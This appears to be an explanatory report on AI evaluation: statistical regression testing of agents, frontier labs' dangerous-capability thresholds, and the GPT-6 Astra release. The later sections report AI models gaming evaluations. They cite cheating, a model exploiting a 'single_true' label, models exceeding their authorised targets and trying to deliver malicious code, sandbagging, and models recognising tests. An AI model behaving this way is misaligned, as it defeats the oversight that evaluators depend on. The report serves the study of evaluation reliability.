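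The team should rerun an exact copy of the current agent, called a frozen baseline, in the same harness as the new version and compare the results. Last month's score isn't good enough, because the tasks, graders or servers may have changed since. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answers to school mathematics problems, and the score rose from 23% to 57% on identical responses.

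Even an exact copy of a model won't reproduce every result. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same model twice with the same command, and 1.3% of its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Changing the hardware or the serving software raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. The overall scores barely moved because the changes cancelled out.

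### Flaky tasks

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others even though the software hasn't changed. Engineers usually treat this as a defect in the test. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that agents normally vary from run to run and that tests have to allow for it.

An agent's results on a task can vary between runs because the agent is unreliable or because the environment or grader is faulty. The team can tell which by running the task's reference solution, say, 20 times. If the solution sometimes fails, the environment or grader is faulty, and the team should remove the task from both versions' scores until someone repairs it. If the solution always passes but the agent passes four times in five, the agent is unreliable and the task should stay. The harness should also save every tool response so that the team can replay failed runs, since *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*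 (2026) finds that current testing tools offer little help with this.

Rerunning a failed task and counting any pass can hide a regression. If a task gets three attempts, a fall in its success rate from 90% to 70% per attempt lowers its overall pass rate only from 99.9% to 97.3%. Mullen and Gunderman advise teams not to block a change because of one noisy run, and to track pass rates over larger batches.

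### Why "no significant drop" is a bad rule

If the rule is to release the new version unless a statistical test finds a significant drop, the team has an incentive to test less, because small tests rarely find anything significant. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which the new model is 20 points worse than the old one, the acceptable loss is five points, and the test has a standard error of ten points. A team using this rule would release the model 56% of the time.

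Large tests, by contrast, can detect drops too small to justify blocking a release. With about 20,000 questions, Kübler and colleagues detected a drop of 0.3 points in a model that stored part of its working memory at lower precision. That loss is probably real, but a company might accept it in exchange for a cheaper model.

### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version. As *Suitability Filter* (2025) explains, the test starts from the assumption that the new version is unacceptably worse, and the data have to disprove this. The team first chooses a margin, *m*, which is the largest loss it will accept. The new version passes if the lower confidence limit of the difference is above minus the margin:

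*d* − 1.645 × *s* / √*n* > −*m*.

Here *d* is the new version's average score minus the current version's, *s* is the standard deviation of the paired differences across tasks, and *n* is the number of independent tasks. The 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% limit, so a version whose true loss equals the margin would pass 5% of the time.

Suppose the margin is 2 points, the observed drop is 0.5 points and the standard deviation is 15 points.

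| Tasks | Standard error | Lower limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.06 | −0.5 − 1.74 = −2.2 | Block |
| 400 | 0.75 | −0.5 − 1.23 = −1.7 | Release |

The same observed drop leads to different decisions because the larger test rules out a loss of two points and the smaller one doesn't. Blocking the release after 200 tasks doesn't mean there is evidence that the new version is worse. Bhardwaj recommends a third verdict, "inconclusive", for results like this. The airline would keep its current agent and could plan a larger test with new tasks. It shouldn't keep adding tasks until the limit falls within the margin, because each time it checks the results, the new version gets another chance to pass by luck.

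The next table compares the two rules, using the same margin and standard deviation.

| Tasks | Chance that a version 3 points worse passes "no significant drop" | Chance that it passes non-inferiority | Chance that an equally good version passes non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 74% | 2% | 16% |
| 100 | 36% | 1% | 38% |
| 200 | 12% | 0.5% | 60% |
| 400 | 1% | 0.1% | 85% |

Under the stricter rule, a small test blocks most good versions, as the last column shows. To have an 80% chance of passing a version whose true loss is *L*, the team needs about 6.18 × *s*² / (*m* − *L*)² tasks. That is 348 tasks if the versions are equally good and 618 if the new one is half a point worse.

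The specification also has to state the confidence level. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a one-sided 97.5% confidence limit, which replaces 1.645 with 1.96. With 400 tasks, the airline's limit would then be −1.97, and the new version would only just pass.

Repeated trials can make such tests expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 trials per scenario, or 5,000 trials for 50 scenarios. At $5 to $15 per trial, that costs $25,000 to $75,000, though at the airline's limit of 50 cents it would cost at most $2,500. A sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, reduced the number of trials by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments. Its stopping rule has to be set before testing begins. By comparing patterns in the agents' steps and tool calls, Bhardwaj also detected changes that pass rates missed. Such changes are a useful early warning,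 but an agent can change how it works without getting worse.

### Where the margin comes from

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* defines the margin as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice, and recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action costs much more than a human review. The airline can start from a break-even calculation. If the new version saves 20 cents per request and each extra failure costs $8 in staff time, the saving covers a drop in the success rate of 0.20 / 8, or 2.5 percentage points. A 2-point margin is then reasonable. If a failure costs $100 because the customer misses a flight, the break-even drop is 0.2 points.

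Testing for a loss that small would take nearly 35,000 tasks, since halving the margin quadruples the number needed. The airline would do better to have staff approve those requests, so that each of the agent's mistakes does less harm.

Medical researchers have long used non-inferiority tests, sometimes with wide margins. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial that tested lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia, using a margin of eight points. A margin is acceptable only if the new option offers some advantage, such as less medicine or a lower price. If the new agent has no advantage over the current one, the airline has no reason to accept any loss.

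Researchers sometimes derive a margin from other differences between models. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a margin of three points because the smallest gain from moving up to a larger model was 5.2 points. Its verdicts hold for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, a narrow range. Reporting that range lets readers see how much the verdicts depend on the margin. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

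Small accepted losses can also add up. Five releases that each lose 1.5 points would all be within the 2-point margin but together leave the agent 7.5 points worse. Zhang, Wu and Qian suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference or setting a budget for the total loss. The airline could test each new version against both the current agent and the one it used in January.

Chance can cause a similar decline. *TAME* (2026) describes a stress test in which an automated process repeatedly edited a system's prompt and used small samples to decide which edits to keep. Without a margin, 45% of the accepted edits did not improve performance, and in 7 of 10 runs performance at some point fell more than two points below an earlier level. With a stricter rule that used a margin of one standard error, no run fell that far, and the final gain was about the same.

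### Behaviours with no acceptable loss

The airline would not accept sending more refunds to strangers, whatever the saving, so the acceptable loss there is zero. But with a margin of zero in the formula, the new version would have to be demonstrably better than the current one to pass, and an equally good version would fail 95% of the time. The comparison also doesn't account for how often the current agent makes the same mistake.

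This criterion is better written as a count, such as no unauthorised refunds in 598 trials on different requests, regardless of how the current version performs. Few behaviours should have such a rule, because it can block a good agent by chance.

### Fifty suites at 5% each

Suppose the airline has 50 independent suites and tests each for a significant drop at the 5% level. If performance hasn't changed, the airline should expect two or three false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Each suite is then tested at 0.1%, so a drop must exceed 3.09 standard errors to count, rather than 1.645.

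This correction makes real losses easier to miss. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated testing a model on 32 groups of 512 items, where one group's loss was slightly larger than the limit. The corrected rule allowed release in 99.7% of simulations, while a non-inferiority rule that every group had to pass allowed it in 2.6%.

The non-inferiority rule needs no correction for the number of suites. An agent must pass every suite, and one that has become unacceptably worse at seat changes has at most a 5% chance of passing the seat-change test, however many other suites there are. But adding suites makes the rule more likely to block a good agent. If an equally good version has an 80% chance of passing each of 50 suites, its chance of passing them all is about 1 in 70,000. Raising its chance of passing all 50 to 80% would take about 1,020 tasks per suite.

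The airline should therefore let only a few important suites block release on their own, and combine the rest. Kübler and colleagues found that pooling all the results works best when a decline affects many tasks. When only one benchmark has declined, comparing the largest drop with what chance would produce works better. An alarm in a suite that can't block release on its own is a reason to read that suite's transcripts.

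Testing many candidates does require a correction. In another simulation by Zhang, Wu and Qian, all 100 candidates were slightly worse than the limit allowed. Releasing any candidate that passed an uncorrected test led to a bad release 97.5% of the time, and correcting the test reduced this to 3.0%. If the airline's new version fails and an engineer rewrites its prompt, the rewritten version is another candidate and needs new test tasks.

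### Losses hidden by a stable average

Suppose 5% of requests are in Spanish and the agent's success rate on them falls from 96% to 76%, while its success rate on all other requests rises by one point. The overall success rate hardly changes. The team should choose which groups of requests to check before the test, because if it searches through enough groups afterwards, it will nearly always find one that has declined.

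Small groups of test examples rarely provide enough evidence to show that a drop is within a narrow margin. Zhang, Wu and Qian trained models to recognise handwritten digits and required that accuracy not fall by more than three points on any digit. They had only 35 to 37 test examples of each digit, and their rule rejected every candidate, even those that were more accurate on average. The airline could write more Spanish tasks, accept a wider margin for Spanish requests, or keep the current agent for them.

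Losses can also be spread across individual tasks and offset by gains on others. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems, and their scores differed by only 0.58 points. Yet 9.1% of answers were right in the first version and wrong in the second, and 8.5% were the reverse. Some of these changes are ordinary variation between runs, so the airline should compare the changes between its current and new agents with those between two runs of the current agent.

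### Declines that users noticed first

AI companies have released changes that passed their tests but made their products worse. Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of this, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026).

| Product | Cause | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | A routing error sent some requests to servers meant for much longer inputs | 5 August to mid-September 2025 |
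| Claude | A configuration error produced stray Thai or Chinese characters and faulty code | 25 August to 2 September 2025 |
| Claude | A compiler bug interfered with the choice of the next token | Late August to 12 September 2025 |
| Claude Code | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 |
| Claude Code | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April 2026 |
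| Claude Code | A new instruction limited the length of replies | 16 to 20 April 2026 |

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Even if all of those had failed, the average success rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point. A routine change then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

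Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy tests. It has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, added a check for unexpected characters, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025, although its main product metrics showed no decline. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team found several small problems but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, repeatedly summarising long conversations reduced accuracy, and a bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI removed the hardware, moved its staff to the same set-up as customers and created a permanent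 team to monitor real-world performance.

The three Claude Code changes in 2026 were released for different reasons. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower performance at the reduced effort level, and the company accepted this for speed. Users disagreed with that tradeoff, so the mistake was accepting too large a loss. The reasoning bug passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use, partly because it appeared only after a long pause. The limit on reply length caused no regressions in the evaluations Anthropic ran before release, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

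Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to remove individual lines to measure their effect. Changes that might reduce the model's intelligence will also get a waiting period and a gradual release. More staff will use the public build, because differences between it and internal builds helped to hide earlier problems (InfoQ, 2026).

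An airline can apply much of this cheaply by adding a task in which the customer replies after two hours, running a few tasks on its live servers every day using staff bookings, and giving the new version to 5% of customers first.

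## How do dangerous-capability thresholds decide the release of frontier models?

The airline mainly worries that a new agent might be worse than the old one. The developer of a frontier model also has to worry that the model has become too good at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers or explaining how to make a weapon. The release decision depends on whether the new model is capable enough to help cause a disaster, which a comparison with the previous model doesn't settle. The airline can look for unauthorised refunds in 598 simulated conversations, but a developer can't run trials of an engineered epidemic. Developers therefore test something safer and infer the danger from the result.

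### From a threat to a release decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks dangerous-capability evaluation into steps. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm (the threat model), design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as withholding it. Company frameworks add a capability threshold, which describes in words the ability that would make the risk serious, and list the safeguards a model needs once it has that ability.

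A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons, for example, if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, beyond what they could have got from the tools available in 2021. OpenAI believes that laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles, so its proxy tasks are written questions about why an experiment went wrong. On one set of questions, the warning score is 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. A model at the High level needs strong security controls, and it needs safeguards against misuse before release.

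Any step in this reasoning can fail. The evaluators may overlook a way of causing harm, or fail to bring out everything the model can do. A model that can't do the proxy task may still be able to do the dangerous one, so a low score may be falsely reassuring. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify their assumptions about misuse by people. They don't see how to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find a route to harm that no human had considered. They want regulators to make developers state and defend each assumption, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate. Since they think many assumptions can't currently be well justified, such a rule would stop much of today's frontier development.

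### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Some tests can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability and others can show that it has one, but few can do both. A model that can't diagnose a failed routine experiment is unlikely to be much use to a would-be bioterrorist, so a low score helps to rule out the danger. A high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because answering questions is easier than guiding a beginner through months of laboratory work. When the test is a real attack on a well-defended browser, success demonstrates the ability directly, but failure may only mean that the model needed more time or better tools.

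Which errors matter depends on the purpose of the test. A score can be too low because the model refused, was poorly prompted or deliberately underperformed, and any of these could make a dangerous model look safe. Leaked answers raise a score, which could cause a false alarm but not false reassurance. If a model fails a test meant to rule out a dangerous capability even though the answers are online, the result is still informative.

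OpenAI used both kinds of evidence for its model GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), it wrote that the model did meet the threshold. The first statement was enough for OpenAI to tighten its controls, which is a sensible response when a model no longer fails a rule-out test.

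### METR's example protocol of 2024

In 2024, METR published an example protocol for measuring whether a model could do serious harm without human help. METR wanted a test that a small team could finish in about a month for a few million dollars, and that an outsider could check.

The tasks ranged from a couple of minutes of simple research to jobs that would take a skilled person a month. METR sorted them into levels 0 to 6, where tasks at level *i* take a person between 4^*i* and 4^(*i*+1) minutes. Evaluators first improved the prompts, the scaffold and sometimes the model itself on a set of development tasks. This was enough when another team could not quickly and predictably get better results. They then ran separate test tasks, with a computing budget worth at least twice what a person would cost.

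To get a score, the evaluators averaged the success rates within each level and added up the averages to get a number *L*. They converted this into a horizon in hours:

*H* = 4^*L* / 60.

If a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels and on none at the last two, *L* is 3.34 and *H* is about 1.7 hours. Every level has the same weight, so adding more easy tasks does not inflate the score.

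The protocol also called for a safety margin, because people will find better ways to use a model after the test. If a developer's limit is 8 hours, its model scores 5 hours, and it expects better tools to double that score, the adjusted score is 10 hours and the model needs the stronger precautions. If the confidence interval included the limit, METR required evaluators either to run all the tasks again, with a statistical correction for repeated testing, or to treat the model as over the limit.

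METR offered one deliberately cautious bound rather than a full list of scores and matching precautions, which it did not feel able to defend. If a model's horizon was below one hour, METR thought that releasing it, or even building a successor with four times the effective compute, was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Frontier models passed one hour long ago, so the bound no longer applies to them, though exceeding it does not prove that they are dangerous.

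METR expected this and meant the protocol as an early warning, after which a developer would often pause and build better tests. It also recognised that a company whose model has just triggered the warning is under intense pressure to write new tests that the model will pass, and has ample opportunity to do so. METR therefore proposed that independent experts, and where possible the public, scrutinise the new tests.

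### The company frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) specifies detailed thresholds and responses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Include production of new chemical or biological weapons, and a doubling of the pace of AI progress | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research |
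| Evidence | Automated tests with warning scores, then deeper studies where needed | Risk reports that cover all its deployed models | Early-warning tests, with alert scores meant to sound before the model reaches the level |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | The company; its Long-Term Benefit Trust gets briefings and can request outside review | An internal governance body |
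| What a crossing entails | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | An account of the risk and the safeguards, with no promise to pause alone | A case that the safeguards are adequate, before general release |

OpenAI sets its thresholds for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is rated Critical if it can write working attacks, without human help, on unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

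At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group treats the warning scores as only part of the evidence. It also considers everything else it knows, including how good the tests are, and can ask for more research. It then recommends what to do, and the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation. OpenAI also allows itself to reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

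In 2025, OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and its Preparedness Framework told the company to "halt further development" until it had. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, objects to this gap and argues that the framework is too vague about the required level of assurance to be much of a commitment. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* adds risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control.

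Thresholds written in words can be ambiguous even to careful readers. Anthropic had to clarify its threshold for AI research within six weeks, according to its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The threshold refers to compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic meant that AI capabilities as a whole were improving twice as fast, but some readers could have thought it meant that researchers had become twice as productive. The difference matters because researchers might write code twice as quickly and still wait just as long for their experiments to run.

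### Anthropic's commitment to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally (Anthropic, 2026). The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and moves some commitments to an appendix about competitors.

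Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Measurement had also become a problem, because an automatic pause is difficult to operate if nobody can tell when it should start. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its AI research thresholds, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and involved more subjective assessments than it would like.

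The obvious objection is that a promise to pause is of little use if it lapses when competitors are close behind, because that is when it matters most. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, but any company can do that without having made a promise.

The argument about competitors is plausible for a long pause, but it is too broad, because a company could use it to justify skipping almost any expensive safeguard. Short pauses seem feasible. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks that summer without waiting for anyone else to do the same.

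### GPT-6 Astra, from test scores to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains enough detail to follow the release decision. These are the results of the four tests for the High threshold in biology.

| Test | Questions | Warning score | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
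| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory methods (ProtocolQA) | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory methods (TroubleshootingBench) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded the warning score on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. It exceeded the warning score for tacit knowledge only because OpenAI counted refusals and partial answers as correct. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or only partly answered another 16. Counting those 16 as correct is right for a rule-out test, since someone who got past the refusals might receive good answers. But a 95% interval around the resulting 54 out of 60 runs from about 80% to 95%, so even this generous score only just exceeds the warning score.

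The warning scores are uncertain. OpenAI set the one for TroubleshootingBench at the 80th percentile of 12 experts' results, so it depends on how two or three of them performed.

OpenAI used another four tests for the Critical threshold in biology, which concerns help for experts creating new threats. In these tests, the model predicts the results of real experiments, mostly unpublished. Astra stayed below the warning score on all four. It came closest when ranking altered virus shells by how well they would assemble. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.528 with the real one, and the warning score was 0.600. For the three newer tests, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help choose the warning scores, and it calls the results preliminary. It also acknowledges that some of the experiments, including one on viruses that infect only bacteria, are far from any actual threat.

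A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Astra found the cause of 78% of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, which OpenAI says is below its warning score.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, few automated tests were still hard enough to measure Astra's abilities. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and got in through a different one that it recalled from a later year. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra again did far better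 than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws.

OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack real, hardened software in a laboratory. They could supervise for safety but not offer ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy they had given it lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took control of an operating system within 12 hours.

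The outside evidence was less clear. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's threshold also refers to "many" critical systems, and its experts described successes against two. No score alone put Astra at the Critical level. OpenAI's staff judged that the two successes, together with the benchmark results, were enough to do so. This more cautious reading seems right when a mistake could do so much harm.

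The safeguards then had to cover both malicious users and the model acting without authorisation. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of manipulative requests for help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because it still failed to refuse about one in twelve, OpenAI added classifiers that block harmful answers, monitoring that can stop an agent's work, and restrictions on who gets the most advanced abilities. Four private testing companies found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new ways to get help with writing attacks, and it took steps to block them.

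The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on an internal report, and OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's framework calls for a way to measure each safeguard and a level it must reach. The public summary gives many of the measurements but not the levels, so a reader can't tell how narrowly Astra passed.

It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its own instruction to "halt further development". In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. Its largest planned run was still on hold at that point, but smaller-scale training continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but the August post still described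 the update as a future task. Unless OpenAI had already settled internally on a standard for Critical safeguards, the pauses, though real and expensive, were narrower than the instruction suggests.

### When a test is used up

A test is saturated when models score so close to the top that it no longer distinguishes between them. Saturation is the aim for a regression suite. A rule-out test becomes a problem before it saturates, as soon as models regularly exceed the warning score, because the result is then the same whether a model is slightly or far too capable.

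OpenAI had already retired two of its older cybersecurity tests for this reason when it assessed Astra, and it is considering retiring two of the four biology tests above. It can keep treating every new model as High without these tests because the safeguards are already in place. The next threshold is more difficult because a company needs evidence that its model is still below it.

Harder tests help for a while, but they take longer to build and are more difficult to interpret. If the task is to predict the result of an experiment, and few people could do so, there is no expert score to compare with. Tests based on real targets give stronger evidence but produce only a few results, each of which depends on details such as which protections were switched on. So as models improve, the evidence tends to shift from a score on hundreds of questions to an expert's account of a handful of attempts.

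Replacing a test also raises METR's worry about companies rewriting their tests under pressure. OpenAI introduced three new Critical-level biology tests for Astra and retired two old ones. It says it began work on the replacements before it tested the model, and it reported results from the old tests one last time. Astra was below the warning scores on the old tests too, so the change did not affect the verdict. Reporting both sets of results is a good rule for any developer because it lets outsiders see whether changing the tests changed the verdict.

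Both old tests had faults. In one, the model had to pick which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some versions of the model inferred this from a label in the test's settings containing "single_true". In the other, a second AI model supplied the answer key, so a high score might have meant only that Astra had learned to copy that model's mistakes.

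### Fixed numbers or judgement?

The best argument for fixed numerical thresholds is that the people who judge whether a model is too dangerous usually work for the company that wants to release it. METR wanted a protocol that evaluators could specify in advance and score mostly objectively, so that as few decisions as possible would depend on the opinions of a small group. Anyone can see that a model scoring 60% is over a published limit of 54%, but when a company promises to consider all the evidence, outsiders can only decide whether to believe its explanation.

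However, developers can commit to numerical limits that nobody can measure. Anthropic's first policy included a safety buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. It had relied on rough estimates instead. Strict rules can also overstate or understate a model's danger. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was probably inflated, while its uncorrected 63.3% on tacit knowledge would have passed as safe. A fixed limit still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose the number, but it has the considerable advantage that they choose it before anyone knows which answer will be convenient.

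Another possibility is to set limits on the computing power used in training, which a developer can measure before the model exists. Computing power is worth tracking, but it is a poor substitute for testing what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that anyone forecasting a model's abilities also has to track changes in its architecture, data and algorithms. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before. A limit on computing power could miss a model that improved in this way, and a safety margin expressed only in computing power could be too small.

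A developer can combine score thresholds with expert judgment by using scores only to add safeguards. Crossing a published warning score would automatically trigger the next level of safeguards, which experts could remove only by publishing evidence from better tests. Experts could also add safeguards at any time, whatever the scores. Under this rule, the perfect score on ExploitBench would have put Astra under Critical-level controls at once, whether or not the model had seen some of the answers. OpenAI did something similar in August when it tightened its controls before it was sure they were needed, but it was not bound by a published score.

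## When should a passing result not be believed?

A rule that adds safeguards when a score crosses a limit doesn't work if a dangerous model scores below the limit. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a success sets a lower bound on a model's abilities, but a failure doesn't set an upper bound.

GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

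This asymmetry matters most for criteria that a system meets by scoring low. If the airline's team tests the new agent carelessly on routine requests, the agent will usually look worse than it is. But careless testing makes it easier to meet the criterion of no unauthorised refunds in 598 trials. If the simulated customers never try to collect a stranger's refund, almost any agent will pass.

A failure is still evidence that a model lacks an ability, and it is stronger evidence if a model with the ability would have been likely to pass. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a model without it never passes the test. If a model with the ability would pass 95% of the time, a failure lowers their estimate to about 5%. If it would pass only 30% of the time because the scaffold is poor, a failure lowers their estimate only to about 41%.

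Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators have no principled way to know how close their results are to a model's best performance. For misuse by people, evaluators may not need to know, because they only have to get better performance from the model than any likely attacker could. Testing versions without safety training can give them an advantage over attackers, provided nobody steals the model.

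A pass obtained by cheating does not show that the model has the ability being tested, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

### Contamination

Contamination means that a model has already been exposed to a test's tasks or answers, usually in its training data. It raises scores, so it mainly undermines criteria that require a high score. The simplest check is to use newer tasks, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra on recently disclosed flaws after the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench.

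The airline's tasks come from private support tickets, so contamination is less likely, but a provider that trains on its customers' data could have included them. The specification could require 50 new tasks written after the new model's training cutoff. Suppose the new version passes 95% of the 200 old tasks and 85% of the new ones. The new tasks may simply be harder, so the current version should attempt them too. If its score falls as much, contamination is a less likely explanation. With 50 new tasks, the margin of error on the ten-point drop is about ten points, so this check can detect only severe contamination.

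New tasks don't make a passing result more credible if the model has trained on situations that resemble the test. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI clarified how this test related to the model's training. It also warned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

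That warning was justified, because Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs in AISI's simulated hacking challenges, described earlier. The two tests differ too much for either result to refute the other, but a release criterion based only on the zero result would have missed this behaviour.

### Under-elicitation and deliberate underperformance

A poor scaffold or a tight budget can hide an ability by accident. A model might also hide one by doing badly on purpose, for example when it recognises a test of hacking skills. Researchers call this sandbagging and are still studying how to detect it. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute published an evaluation of ten detection methods.

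Sandbagging is hard to tell from ordinary variation. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's newer model did slightly worse on the biology tests for the High threshold. He worries about sandbagging here, though he says this is more because he worries about it generally. A small drop could also come from chance or from more frequent refusals. The drop made little difference in this case because OpenAI treated the model as High anyway. If the safeguards had depended on the score, OpenAI would have needed to find the cause.

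One possible check is to train a copy of the model briefly on correct answers. If its score rises more than such brief training could explain, the model probably had the ability already. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work for known kinds of software flaw. The check can't reveal an attack method that no human has discovered, because nobody can write the training examples.

An ordinary product team has more reason to worry that its test is too easy to pass. The airline can check this by running the suite on a copy of the agent without the identity-check rule in its instructions. If the copy also makes no unauthorised refunds, the suite can't detect them, and the new version's clean record is very weak evidence that it won't make them.

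### Recognition of the test

Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. The figure comes from one pre-release test, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

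In October 2025, Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. The tests were different, so the two figures don't measure a trend. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects more comparable figures from Anthropic, which uses tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, a second model judged that awareness of being tested had affected a real choice. The figure was 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models.

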